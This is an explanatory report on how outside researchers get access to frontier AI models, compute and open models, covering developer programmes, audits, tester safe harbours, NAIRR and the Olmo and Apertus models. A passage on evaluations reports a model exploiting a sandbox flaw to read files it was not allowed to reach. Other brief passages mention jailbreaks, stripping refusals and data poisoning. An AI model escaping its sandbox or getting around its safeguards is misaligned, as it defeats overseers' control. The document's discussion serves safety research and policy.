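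The author expected the last two causes to matter less. Philanthropists could probably pay for access if developers sold it at cost, and a model that a developer has tuned for its own research should do well on similar work elsewhere. The second argument applies only to using a model. Researchers cannot study whether further training would remove a model's safeguards unless they have access to train it.

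### Why the same delay could cost more later

If AI speeds up research by a factor U, and outsiders get models δ months late, the insiders' advantage at time T is:

**advantage = U(T) ÷ U(T − δ)**

If U doubles every three months, a three-month delay gives insiders a twofold advantage. If the doubling speeds up, the same delay gives them a larger advantage each year. The forum post illustrates this with numbers from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how much AI will speed up software research. Every figure in this table is a forecast or follows from one, and the two delayed figures for June 2028 have question marks beside them in the post.

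| Date | Speed-up for insiders | Three months behind | Insiders' advantage | Six months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 9× | 3.3× | 25× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 20× | 9× | about 190× |

In the first row, outsiders who are three months behind work at about 70% of the insiders' speed, and less than a year later at about 5%. The author concludes that equal access might do more for outside safety research than ten times as many staff.

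That conclusion depends on the later rows, because a 1.4-fold disadvantage is much easier to make up by hiring. The later rows assume an explosive acceleration nobody has observed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. The author also expects the table to overstate the gap, since most outsiders work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. The reasoning still supports agreeing on the terms of access now, while developers give up little by granting equal access.

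### What the companies' research schemes offer

Most large schemes help people use models. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). In August Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists and offered credits of up to $50,000 per project.

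| Scheme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers with recent publications in natural science, mathematics, computing or engineering | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of research groups at universities and non-profit institutes, in similar fields | 1 to 25 seats for 12 months, free or $15 a month |
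| Anthropic's AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 of credits per project |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers studying AI's risks, responsible use and social effects | Up to $1,000 of API credits for 12 months |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | Free API credits |

The first row gives the terms from OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* as of November, when applications opened. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* lists the usual prices of Anthropic's seats as $20 and $100 a month, so a group with 25 of the $100 seats would save $25,500 a year under Anthropic's offer. But Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) excludes the API, which a laboratory would use to run automated tests. The company also decides who is eligible "in its sole discretion" and can change or end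 the offer at any time, although groups already on it keep their price for the rest of their term.

The schemes for studying AI are smaller or more selective. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in credits. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the full amount buys about 20,000 short test questions, each using 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, or about 40 long software tasks, each using 2 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months. By then the model they wanted to study may no longer be the newest.

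In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers at US national laboratories and universities, or about $2,000 each. Selected laboratory leaders also get some models early, which makes this one of the few arrangements for scientists that reduce delay as well as cost.

Credits do little to close the gap in model access. OpenAI's $1,000 in credits covers only publicly available models, and in 2025 Anthropic excluded non-public and experimental models from its safety programme. When Anthropic announced its seats, it still limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models. Its verification programme for life scientists now gives vetted applicants Mythos, much as trusted access does for cyber defenders. One commenter on the forum post did not know of a similar programme for people who need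 fewer limits on AI research.

### The authorization gap

A researcher who wins access may still lack permission to use it. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, calls this the authorization gap. In *After the Award* (2026), she examined the public terms of ten access programmes, with two separate AI-assisted readings of each.

She expected to find many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, and both readings found just three. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. They were much vaguer about what happened afterwards:

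- six did not state how long access would last
- seven reported nothing about use or results, beyond at most the number of awards
- five to seven did not assign responsibility for how people used the access
- eight or nine did not clearly let a researcher start the intended work without further action by the university

The two readings often disagreed about the last item, which also includes unclear cases. That item shows that the documents leave a question open, not that eight or nine programmes actually keep researchers waiting.

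Lavinda also followed her own award, a 25-seat workspace that she wanted supervised students to use with public scientific data. Her university required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether the plan was allowed and received an automatic ticket. When her observation ended 18 days later, nobody had given her a substantive answer. One case can't show how common this is, and an 18-day wait may be ordinary for a university. Still, the developer could count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, even though the research had not begun.

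Anthropic may deactivate a plan awarded under its offer for scientists after 90 consecutive days without use, so a laboratory that waits four months for permission could lose access before sending its first request. The University of Maryland publishes a guide for research groups that covers eligibility, prices and how to apply. Other universities could publish similar guides and name an official who must decide on requests for permission by a set date. Lavinda wants programmes to report how many awards lead to any use, how many receive clearance, how long recipients take to start and whether they continue.

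### What evaluators get before release

Developers give a few specialist groups much deeper access, which a university with $1,000 of credits does not get. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and a "railfree" form, and could read its raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI also answered questions about the main claims in METR's earlier risk report.

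METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still can't tell what a developer asked an evaluator to remove, or whether another evaluator wrote a less favorable report that was never published. A METR researcher who commented on the forum post thought it would be unreasonable for a developer to block publication without a good reason. The researcher also expected METR to alert the government if it lacked the access needed to rule out an imminent catastrophe.

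Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself but also gives outsiders versions of its models with and without training to refuse harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox during tests to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident's severity as low.

In Europe this deeper access is becoming an obligation. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the EU's AI Act, evaluators are supposed to get versions with as few safeguards as possible, as another commenter on the forum post pointed out. Otherwise a refusal could hide a dangerous ability, and a criminal who found a jailbreak would learn more about the model than its official testers did. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the Code. This provision helps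 people who evaluate models for danger, but not a biologist who wants an unfiltered model for her own research.

### From evaluations to audits

Testing a finished model can't reveal whether a company stores its weights carelessly or lets staff run internal models without supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company, much as financial auditors do. They would check its safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

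For this they would need a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its compute, minutes of its decisions and interviews with its staff. The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** matches the best of current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge particular systems. The proposal recommends this as a minimum for every frontier developer.
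- **Level 2** gives them more confidential information and a view of the whole company. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** require methods that don't exist yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

So even the audits that Brundage and colleagues want in the near term could fail to detect deliberate deception by a company. These audits would still catch honest mistakes and make lying harder. A level 2 audit should find faults like the weak controls behind the 2026 sandbox escapes, because it covers internal use as well as products on sale.

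Audits also go out of date. A change to a model or its filters can make a finding wrong within days, so each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Auditors who depend on a company for income may be reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and call for research into other ways to pay for audits. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, which leaves little time to train enough auditors.

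### Legal protection for good-faith testers

When researchers who have no contract with a developer test whether its model will help attack a hospital, they have to send it the same requests that an attacker would. The developer's monitoring may flag these requests, and the developer can close the account or threaten legal action. OpenAI's access programme supports research on misuse, but participants must still follow the company's usage policies. Anyone who thinks OpenAI has suspended them by mistake has to appeal to OpenAI.

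A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow set rules. Brundage and colleagues call for both developers and lawmakers to provide safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices. A developer can promise not to sue testers or close their accounts, but that promise binds only the developer, whereas a law could protect testers of every model in the country.

The rules must separate testers from attackers by what they do, since both may claim good intentions. A tester might have to register, use only test systems, avoid other people's data, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. These rules would protect a researcher who made a model write attack code in a sandbox, but not one who tried the code on a real hospital's systems. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving a gap in liability, so anyone harmed by a careless tester should still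 be able to claim compensation.

Legal protection keeps honest researchers from being punished for what they find. It doesn't give them a version of the model without safeguards or a view of its internals, so it complements the evaluators' deeper access but can't replace it.

### Misuse, theft and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give outsiders this access. A version without safeguards would help a criminal who got hold of a tester's login. Letting more people reach a model's internals gives thieves more ways to steal its weights. Training access and raw chains of thought can also reveal how the developer built the model, which is very valuable information to competitors.

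Developers can reduce the risk of misuse by vetting testers, monitoring them and keeping the most dangerous versions of a model on site. They can lower the risk of theft by letting researchers study a model's internal states through an interface, without giving them the weights. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to see, though the auditors would then have to trust its output. These measures slow the work down, and none removes the risk entirely.

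Another comment on the forum post makes a good case that the extra cost will shrink. As companies hire more people and their models become more dangerous, they will want systems that stay safe even if a spy has an employee's login. The same systems would make it safer to admit outsiders. Adding one outsider for every five employees with access would raise the total risk by about 20% if each outsider posed the same risk as an employee. Outsiders may be riskier than employees because the company does not hire or supervise them, but it can also give them narrower access.

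Commenters disagreed about whether groups with special access should disclose it. Disclosure makes them a target for hackers and encourages others to ask the developer for the same access. But if they keep quiet, nobody else can tell whether anyone independent has tested the full model. A developer could publish which organisations examined each model and which versions they had, without naming the people who hold the logins.

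According to the forum post, giving access to three to five organisations might provide most of the value of equal access. Starting with that number is sensible for versions that lack safeguards, since each extra login adds risk, but the developer should not be the only one to choose the organisations. There is little reason to stop at five for stable versions, answer probabilities and credits, which add much less danger.

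## Supplying universities with computing power

A developer can give a university laboratory access to its model, but some research also needs many chips. For example, to find out whether filtering the training data makes a model safer, researchers have to train one model on the filtered data and another on the full data. Most universities can afford to do that only with small models.

### How short of compute universities are

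Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five together with companies. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations, so the list doesn't include every model. But no reasonable change in the selection would close the gap between companies and universities.

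The figures usually quoted for academics' computing power date from April 2024. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not link several machines for one job. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so its respondents may not be typical, and it is now more than two and a half years old.

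Newer studies count the GPUs that researchers report in their papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Published counts are often too low. Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers with their first authors, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

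Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, looked at language research up to 2025. Among papers that gave full details of their GPUs, the median set-up in 2025 could do 1,248 trillion operations a second, about as much as four A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Both studies include papers by company researchers, so the figures for universities alone are probably lower.

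That median was still about 14 times higher than in 2020, a growth rate of 1.7 times a year. The world's total AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers who publish therefore have much more compute than they used to, but a shrinking share of the total.

### Which subjects academics leave

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in 25 branches of machine learning. They gauged how much compute each branch needed by how often abstracts contained words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". When such words became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. The fall was steeper in language modelling (2.76%) and machine translation (2.18%).

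Academics moved towards work that needs less compute and studying models that companies had already published. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers on Google's BERT language model and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the notable models that needed the most compute in the early 2010s, but about 10% in the early 2020s.

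Besiroglu and colleagues worry that influential models will get less independent scrutiny as a result. But their figures are correlations, and compute is only one possible cause. Companies also attract academics with salaries and private data, and some academics may leave a crowded subject because it offers them fewer new ideas.

More chips may not make the average paper much better. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported capacity but only 27% to 32% of citations. Papers with ten times the capacity ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher by citations. This is a good reason not to judge a public scheme by how many chips it buys. But the comparison covers only finished papers, so it can't show the value of studies that nobody could run for lack of computing power.

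### How a public scheme hands out computing time

In a public compute scheme, a government funds computers or persuades companies to donate time on theirs, and researchers apply to use them for free. The largest American example for AI is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

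Publicly funded supercomputer centres supply most of the listed hardware. In January 2026 they had 1,360 H100-class chips and many older ones. The pilot can use only some of the chips' time, so CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, which estimated the pilot's capacity in 2024, had to count the hours available for AI projects as well as the chips.

Companies donate cloud time, credits and software. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100 chips, equivalent to running about 114 of them for a year. Donors can stop giving. The January list showed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "On Pause".

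A laboratory that wants to study why a model states falsehoods would go through these steps:

1. It checks that it is eligible. The work must involve AI, everyone on the team must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, and the team must use the resources within 12 months and publish the results openly.
2. It can test its code first with a start-up award, which gives it one machine for up to three months. Reviewers decide on these within two weeks.
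3. It writes a request of up to three pages, explaining the research, the number of GPU-hours it needs (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), the technical help it wants and the team's experience.
4. At least two reviewers assess the request, in rounds held about once a month.
5. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches approved projects to machines. It may reduce the hours or choose a different machine if demand is too high.
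6. The laboratory hears within three months, and then needs another one to three weeks to get set up.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) instead holds a Resource Allocation Competition, with separate technical and scientific reviews, and scales GPU requests. A yearly competition makes projects easier to compare, but accepting applications at any time suits AI research better because the best open-weight model can change several times a year.

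Users also need skilled staff to help them. Running one job across many chips takes specialist skill, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that PhD students often work alone or in small teams, without the dedicated engineers that companies have. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) suggests hiring research software engineers, partly because academic software often stops working when its author changes jobs. In the NAIRR pilot's scheme for courses, the instructor or a teaching assistant is meant to be the main source of technical support, which could rule out a small college where nobody has provided such support before.

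### From a task force to an operations centre

The idea of a NAIRR goes back to a task force that began in 2020. NSF started the pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The first call for projects emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", according to the pilot's instructions to applicants.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an operations centre to make it permanent, and NSF invited bids that September. By then the pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators in 18 months. After two and a half years it had reached about 900, more than half of them in the latest year.

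On 1 September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will coordinate the suppliers, build a single website for finding and requesting resources, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot.

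NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) states that the centre will not get funds to acquire or run the computers that researchers use, do its own research, or hold competitions for new resources. The centre can therefore make existing machines easier to use, but someone else has to pay for more of them. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

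The NSF announcement links the centre to a separate programme of state and regional hubs meant to widen access to computing. Whether laboratories spend less time waiting for GPUs will depend more on those hubs, the supercomputer centres' own budgets and the donors than on the $35 million.

### What different sums could pay for

The award comes to $7 million a year, or about $14,000 for each of the roughly 500 teams and educators that joined the pilot in its latest year. That could pay for a good deal of help and training.

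We can compare it with the cost of research by assuming that one GPU-hour costs $2. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. Buying the machine cost less than $200,000, or under 60 cents per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff.

Awards vary in size. In the worked example that Dahan and colleagues give applicants, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects, worth $6,000 at this price. Konwinski puts the cost of training a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and the table uses $1 billion as a low figure.

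| Sum | GPU-hours | Safety research it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (the class example) | 3,000 | Train a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and watch how a fault develops |
| $35,000 | 17,500 | Study the internals of a model as large as Kimi K3 for a month, or train one model with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data |
| $2 million (Voltage Park's donation) | 1 million | Train about 67 models of that second size, to compare many ways of filtering |
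| $7 million (one year of the award, if it could buy compute) | 3.5 million | Fund 200 projects at $35,000 each |
| $1 billion (one frontier training run) | 500 million | Build one frontier model to study, or fund about 28,000 projects at $35,000 each |

The training costs are based on timings by Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that four A100s could train a model with 1 billion weights in 18 days, and that eight could train one with 6.9 billion weights in 77 days. The larger model is the same size as those in the filtering study *Deep Ignorance*. The estimate for a month with K3 assumes 24 H100s, a few more than are needed to hold its weights. None of the estimates includes salaries or failed attempts.

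Some of the cheapest research is also useful. Each attempt to remove the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $200, so a $6,000 grant would pay for about 30 attempts. A laboratory could use them to test whether a new safeguard withstands this kind of attack.

So a public scheme can support a lot of safety research without matching a company's budget. A scheme of the present size also couldn't easily create another frontier developer. All 1,360 H100-class chips on the pilot's list would need about 42 years to supply 500 million GPU-hours, even if they did nothing else. The fear that each new developer adds another chance of a serious accident is therefore a weak objection to this kind of public compute.

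Research on small models can answer only some safety questions, though, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Academics still depend on developers for access to those.

### How California and Switzerland do it

*How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026) describes a different design. Colleges buy GPUs and keep them on their own campuses, while the San Diego Supercomputer Center and CENIC, a non-profit network for education, handle operations, security and support for all the campuses. In March 2026 the system, called CENIC AIR, had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses. Only 14 of California's 400 or more colleges and universities are in the top research category and might be able to afford their own staff for this work.

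The state's community colleges want all 116 of their members to join. Their proposal, *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, asks California for a one-time $9 million for hardware and $12 million a year for power, staff, maintenance, training and connecting the system to the colleges' other software. Over five years, hardware would account for only 13% of the $69 million total. If a government pays for chips but not for the staff and electricity needed to run them, before long few people will be able to use them.

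This hardware would mostly run finished models for teaching rather than train new ones. The colleges expect it to cost a fraction of what companies charge. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California's previous contract with OpenAI charged at least $10 a month per ChatGPT user. At that price, accounts for all 2.2 million community college students would cost $264 million a year. The comparison favors the shared system, which could not serve that many people equally well for $12 million, but the price gap is large enough to justify a trial.

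The University of California is considering a similar plan but has made no formal proposal, and all three of the state's public systems still buy commercial AI.

Switzerland has concentrated its chips instead. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that a national programme would soon offer Swiss universities 10,000 H100s. That is more than seven times the number of H100-class chips on the American pilot's list in January 2026, though Switzerland has a small fraction of America's population. A concentrated system can train large models, as Switzerland's national model shows. Such training requires chips to exchange data constantly, so shared campus machines are poorly suited to it, but they work well for teaching and smaller experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues list Britain's public AI Research Resource with NAIRR as an attempt to reduce academics' shortage of computing power.

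### Why richer universities use most of the time

Free computing time is unevenly distributed among universities. NSF has shared general research computers for decades, now through a program called ACCESS. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023, universities in the top research category, known as R1, had about 71% of the users of these computers and about three-quarters of the computing time.

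*Stony the Road We Trod*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that universities outside R1 received 25% of federal research spending in 2023. Their share of computing time was about the same, so the national computers did little to change the inequality between universities.

Allen and Taufer explain how a rich university's advantages build up. It has staff who help write proposals, and it can give professors time off from teaching. Those proposals win money, which pays for more staff and equipment. Professors at smaller universities do more of the paperwork themselves and teach more. Short deadlines add to their disadvantage. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science with a first deadline about six weeks later.

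The NAIRR pilot's three-page request is much less demanding. But its reviewers also consider the team's experience, and the pilot advises applicants to show experience at a similar scale. A laboratory that has never had many GPUs can't easily do that. The start-up awards help, if people at smaller universities hear about them.

Many more people use supercomputers through simple websites than directly. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, counted 35,185 people who ran jobs through "science gateways", websites that offer a particular scientific tool, and 11,524 who ran jobs without one. Yet the gateway jobs used 3% of the computing. So a scheme could truthfully report tens of thousands of new users while most of the machine time went to the same large projects as before. In June 2026 ACCESS reported 58,952 users at 2,082 institutions,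 but a breakdown of computing hours by type of university would be a better measure of fairness than either number.

Some concentration of computing hours may be justified, because large projects may need the best-equipped teams and splitting the hours equally could leave everyone with too few. But the weak link between GPU capacity and citations suggests that the heaviest users would lose little if they gave up some of their hours. One remedy is to reserve part of the hours for first-time users and non-R1 universities, with a support engineer assigned to each project. This is a good time to settle such rules, because NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027 and the NAIRR centre is still deciding how it will work.

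### Rules for a public scheme

**Eligibility.** The NAIRR pilot requires users to work in the United States but requires citizenship for only a few resources, so the many foreign students in American laboratories are eligible for the rest. ACCESS also accepts company researchers if they publish their work. This rule keeps firms from using public machines for private products, but it can cause trouble in safety research, because a team that tests how to remove a model's safeguards may produce a dangerous version. The rule should let such a team publish its findings while keeping the altered weights and the exact recipe private.

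Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority for computing time to research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and security. The NAIRR pilot began with that emphasis but has since broadened. In January 2026, one of its six focus areas combined interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery.

A scheme that reserved a fifth of the time on 1,360 chips for safety research would provide about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 136 $35,000 projects. Biologists and physicists who use the same machines could object that their work matters as much, and other applicants would be tempted to relabel their projects as safety research. Reviewers who know the field could catch most relabelling, and the scheme could release unused hours to all users each month.

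NSF has made the operations centre responsible for setting security requirements for users, partners and machines. A university that stores a model that lacks safeguards, or patient records for training a model, needs stricter controls than one that only teaches a class. The pilot already lists a secure environment for analysing sensitive federal data.

Another problem is that the pilot's committee for matching projects to machines includes representatives of every supplier, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory that plans to look for faults in a company's model may not want that company to read its plan first. Applicants can ask to hide their requests from private partners, but only if they are applying solely for government-funded resources. The pilot could extend that choice to all applicants by letting only public staff read the research plans and telling the companies only how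 many credits each project needs.

**Screening for danger.** The pilot's six published criteria for research requests are the project's fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility and need for the resources, the team's experience, and the amount requested. None addresses whether the project could do harm. A university may run its own checks, but those are more likely to cover experiments on people or with pathogens than the training of a biology model.

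It makes sense to ask applicants on the form whether their project will remove safeguards and whether it will train a model on data about pathogens or cyberattacks. Specialists would then review a project only if the applicant answers yes to either question or plans an unusually large training run. Screening every request closely would waste reviewers' time, because an attacker who needs $200 of computing can rent it.

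Someone also has to check that project teams do what they promised. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that projects sharing computers across institutions record who authorised the work and what resources it used, and agree in advance on who can pause it. He founded a company in this field and may profit from such rules. They would still cost little to adopt, because supercomputer centres already track the hours each project uses. A centre with a named person who can stop a job could act within hours if a class project turned out to be training something else.

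## Building open models in universities and public bodies

Public AI projects have looked for work that companies leave undone. Even a university with computing time can't copy Anthropic or OpenAI, whose training runs cost billions of dollars, and few people need a weaker version of a model they can already rent. Some projects publish a model together with everything that went into it, so that others can study how it came to behave as it does. Others build models for languages that commercial models handle badly. The most ambitious proposal is for universities to pool their resources and work near the frontier.

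### Olmo, a model built for study

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its first Olmo models in February 2024. *OLMo* (2024) explains that Ai2 released them so that researchers could study the strengths, biases and risks of language models. The first models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and the next series, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), went up to 32 billion.

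*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear account of what it took to train the largest model in the third series. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, more than Voltage Park's whole donation to the American computing pilot. The $2.75 million covers the final training run but not salaries or the research that led to the run. If each of the roughly 30 core contributors cost $200,000 a year, their pay would come to $6 million a year, more than twice the computing cost.

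Ai2 released the final weights, checkpoints from every stage of training, the training text, the code and the logs. It also published smaller samples of the text so that a laboratory with few GPUs can repeat experiments on them.

A laboratory studying why a model states falsehoods can search Olmo's training text for the source of a false statement, and test copies of the model saved during training to find out when it began making the statement. It can't do either with Kimi K3. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 also lets researchers trace the model's written reasoning back to its training data, which no other reasoning model allowed at the time.

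Openness also helps researchers interpret their results. In one popular training method, a model attempts mathematics problems and gets a reward when a program confirms its answer. Earlier studies found that meaningless rewards could work as well as true ones if the model had already seen the test questions. Most research on the method used open-weight models with secret training data, so outsiders could not check whether a model had seen them. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for experiments with this method, along with practice problems that it had checked for overlap with all the earlier training text. Laboratories can use this version to find out whether the method teaches a model something new or only brings out what it has memorised.

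In its own tests, Ai2 compared Olmo 3.1, a slightly later version, with Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size, and with the first version of Switzerland's Apertus. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | Apertus (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 0.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
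| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 27.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 70.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 93.8 | 86.5 | 70.4 |

Olmo came close to Qwen 3 overall with about a sixth as much training text, but it was released later. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, dates Qwen 3 to April 2025 and Olmo 3 to November. The table puts Apertus at a disadvantage because it had no reasoning mode at that point.

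None of these models performs close to today's leaders, partly because they are smaller. In September 2026, even the best model that ran on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used. For research on how training data shapes behaviour, a weaker model with known data is often more useful than a stronger one with secret data. But a laboratory would still need access to a frontier model to check whether its findings hold there.

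### Apertus, a model for Switzerland's languages

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. It is as open as Olmo, but its builders put more effort into languages and the rights of the people who wrote the training text.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They had a core team of 17 and used up to 4,096 GPUs. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing budget at over 10 million GPU-hours, which would cost at least $20 million at $2 an hour. That budget also covers other Swiss research models.

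The Apertus team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out. It also used a training method that skips some of the words in each passage, so the model is never trained to reproduce the whole passage. This largely stopped Apertus from repeating text word for word, even text it had been trained on 128 times. The team published the artificial passages it had added to the training data to study memorisation and data poisoning, in which an attacker hides harmful examples in the text. Other laboratories can use these passages to test whether they can detect such tampering, which they could not do if the training data were secret.

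*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads a year after its launch, but that its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because the office handles private papers in several languages. Singapore's national AI programme adapted the model for South-East Asian languages, partly because it needed to know exactly what the training data contained. Swiss researchers have also used Apertus as a base for medical models.

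Others found Apertus too weak. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model and likes it for translation, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it for answering citizens' questions and had not used it for any client. Liip's main complaint was that the model's answers went beyond the sources it was given. Some of the errors came from the search software around the model.

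Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio and has an optional reasoning mode. CSCS (2026) quotes one of the project's leaders saying that it "is not about competing with frontier models". The team made the new version by training the old one further. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports that this took 2 trillion tokens for the larger model, or 13% of the original amount.

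A country that wants a model in its own language could add training to an existing open model for far less than the cost of starting again, as Singapore did. Good text in the language may be harder to find than chips. In October a Swiss trade magazine reported that Apertus had become much better at Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, and that the Romansh language organisation, Lia Rumantscha, said its own translation system had contributed. Training from scratch makes sense mainly for a country that wants control over all the data, as Switzerland did.

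### Plans for a shared project near the frontier

Konwinski sees the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger and wants a research commons that could work at the frontier. He says its needs include frontier-scale compute, access to the best existing models, leading researchers, operational staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He accepts that it would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. He also writes that the answer is "not openness at all costs".

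Konwinski's Laude Institute brought researchers from universities and industry to San Francisco on 30 June 2026 for a one-day meeting called Open Frontier. Heath (2026) reports in *The AI frontier is closing* that discussion centred on how much talent, compute and data a few closed companies had gathered. Konwinski wrote that those present resolved to build the commons. His account gives no budget, site or governing body for it.

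Konwinski has put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a non-profit with a public benefit corporation attached, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). By June 2026 it had made small, fast grants to 15 research teams and was backing larger university laboratories, including Terence Tao's group at UCLA. The institute's first major grant provides $3 million a year for five years to a computing laboratory at Berkeley that opens in 2027, according to Bridge Middle East.

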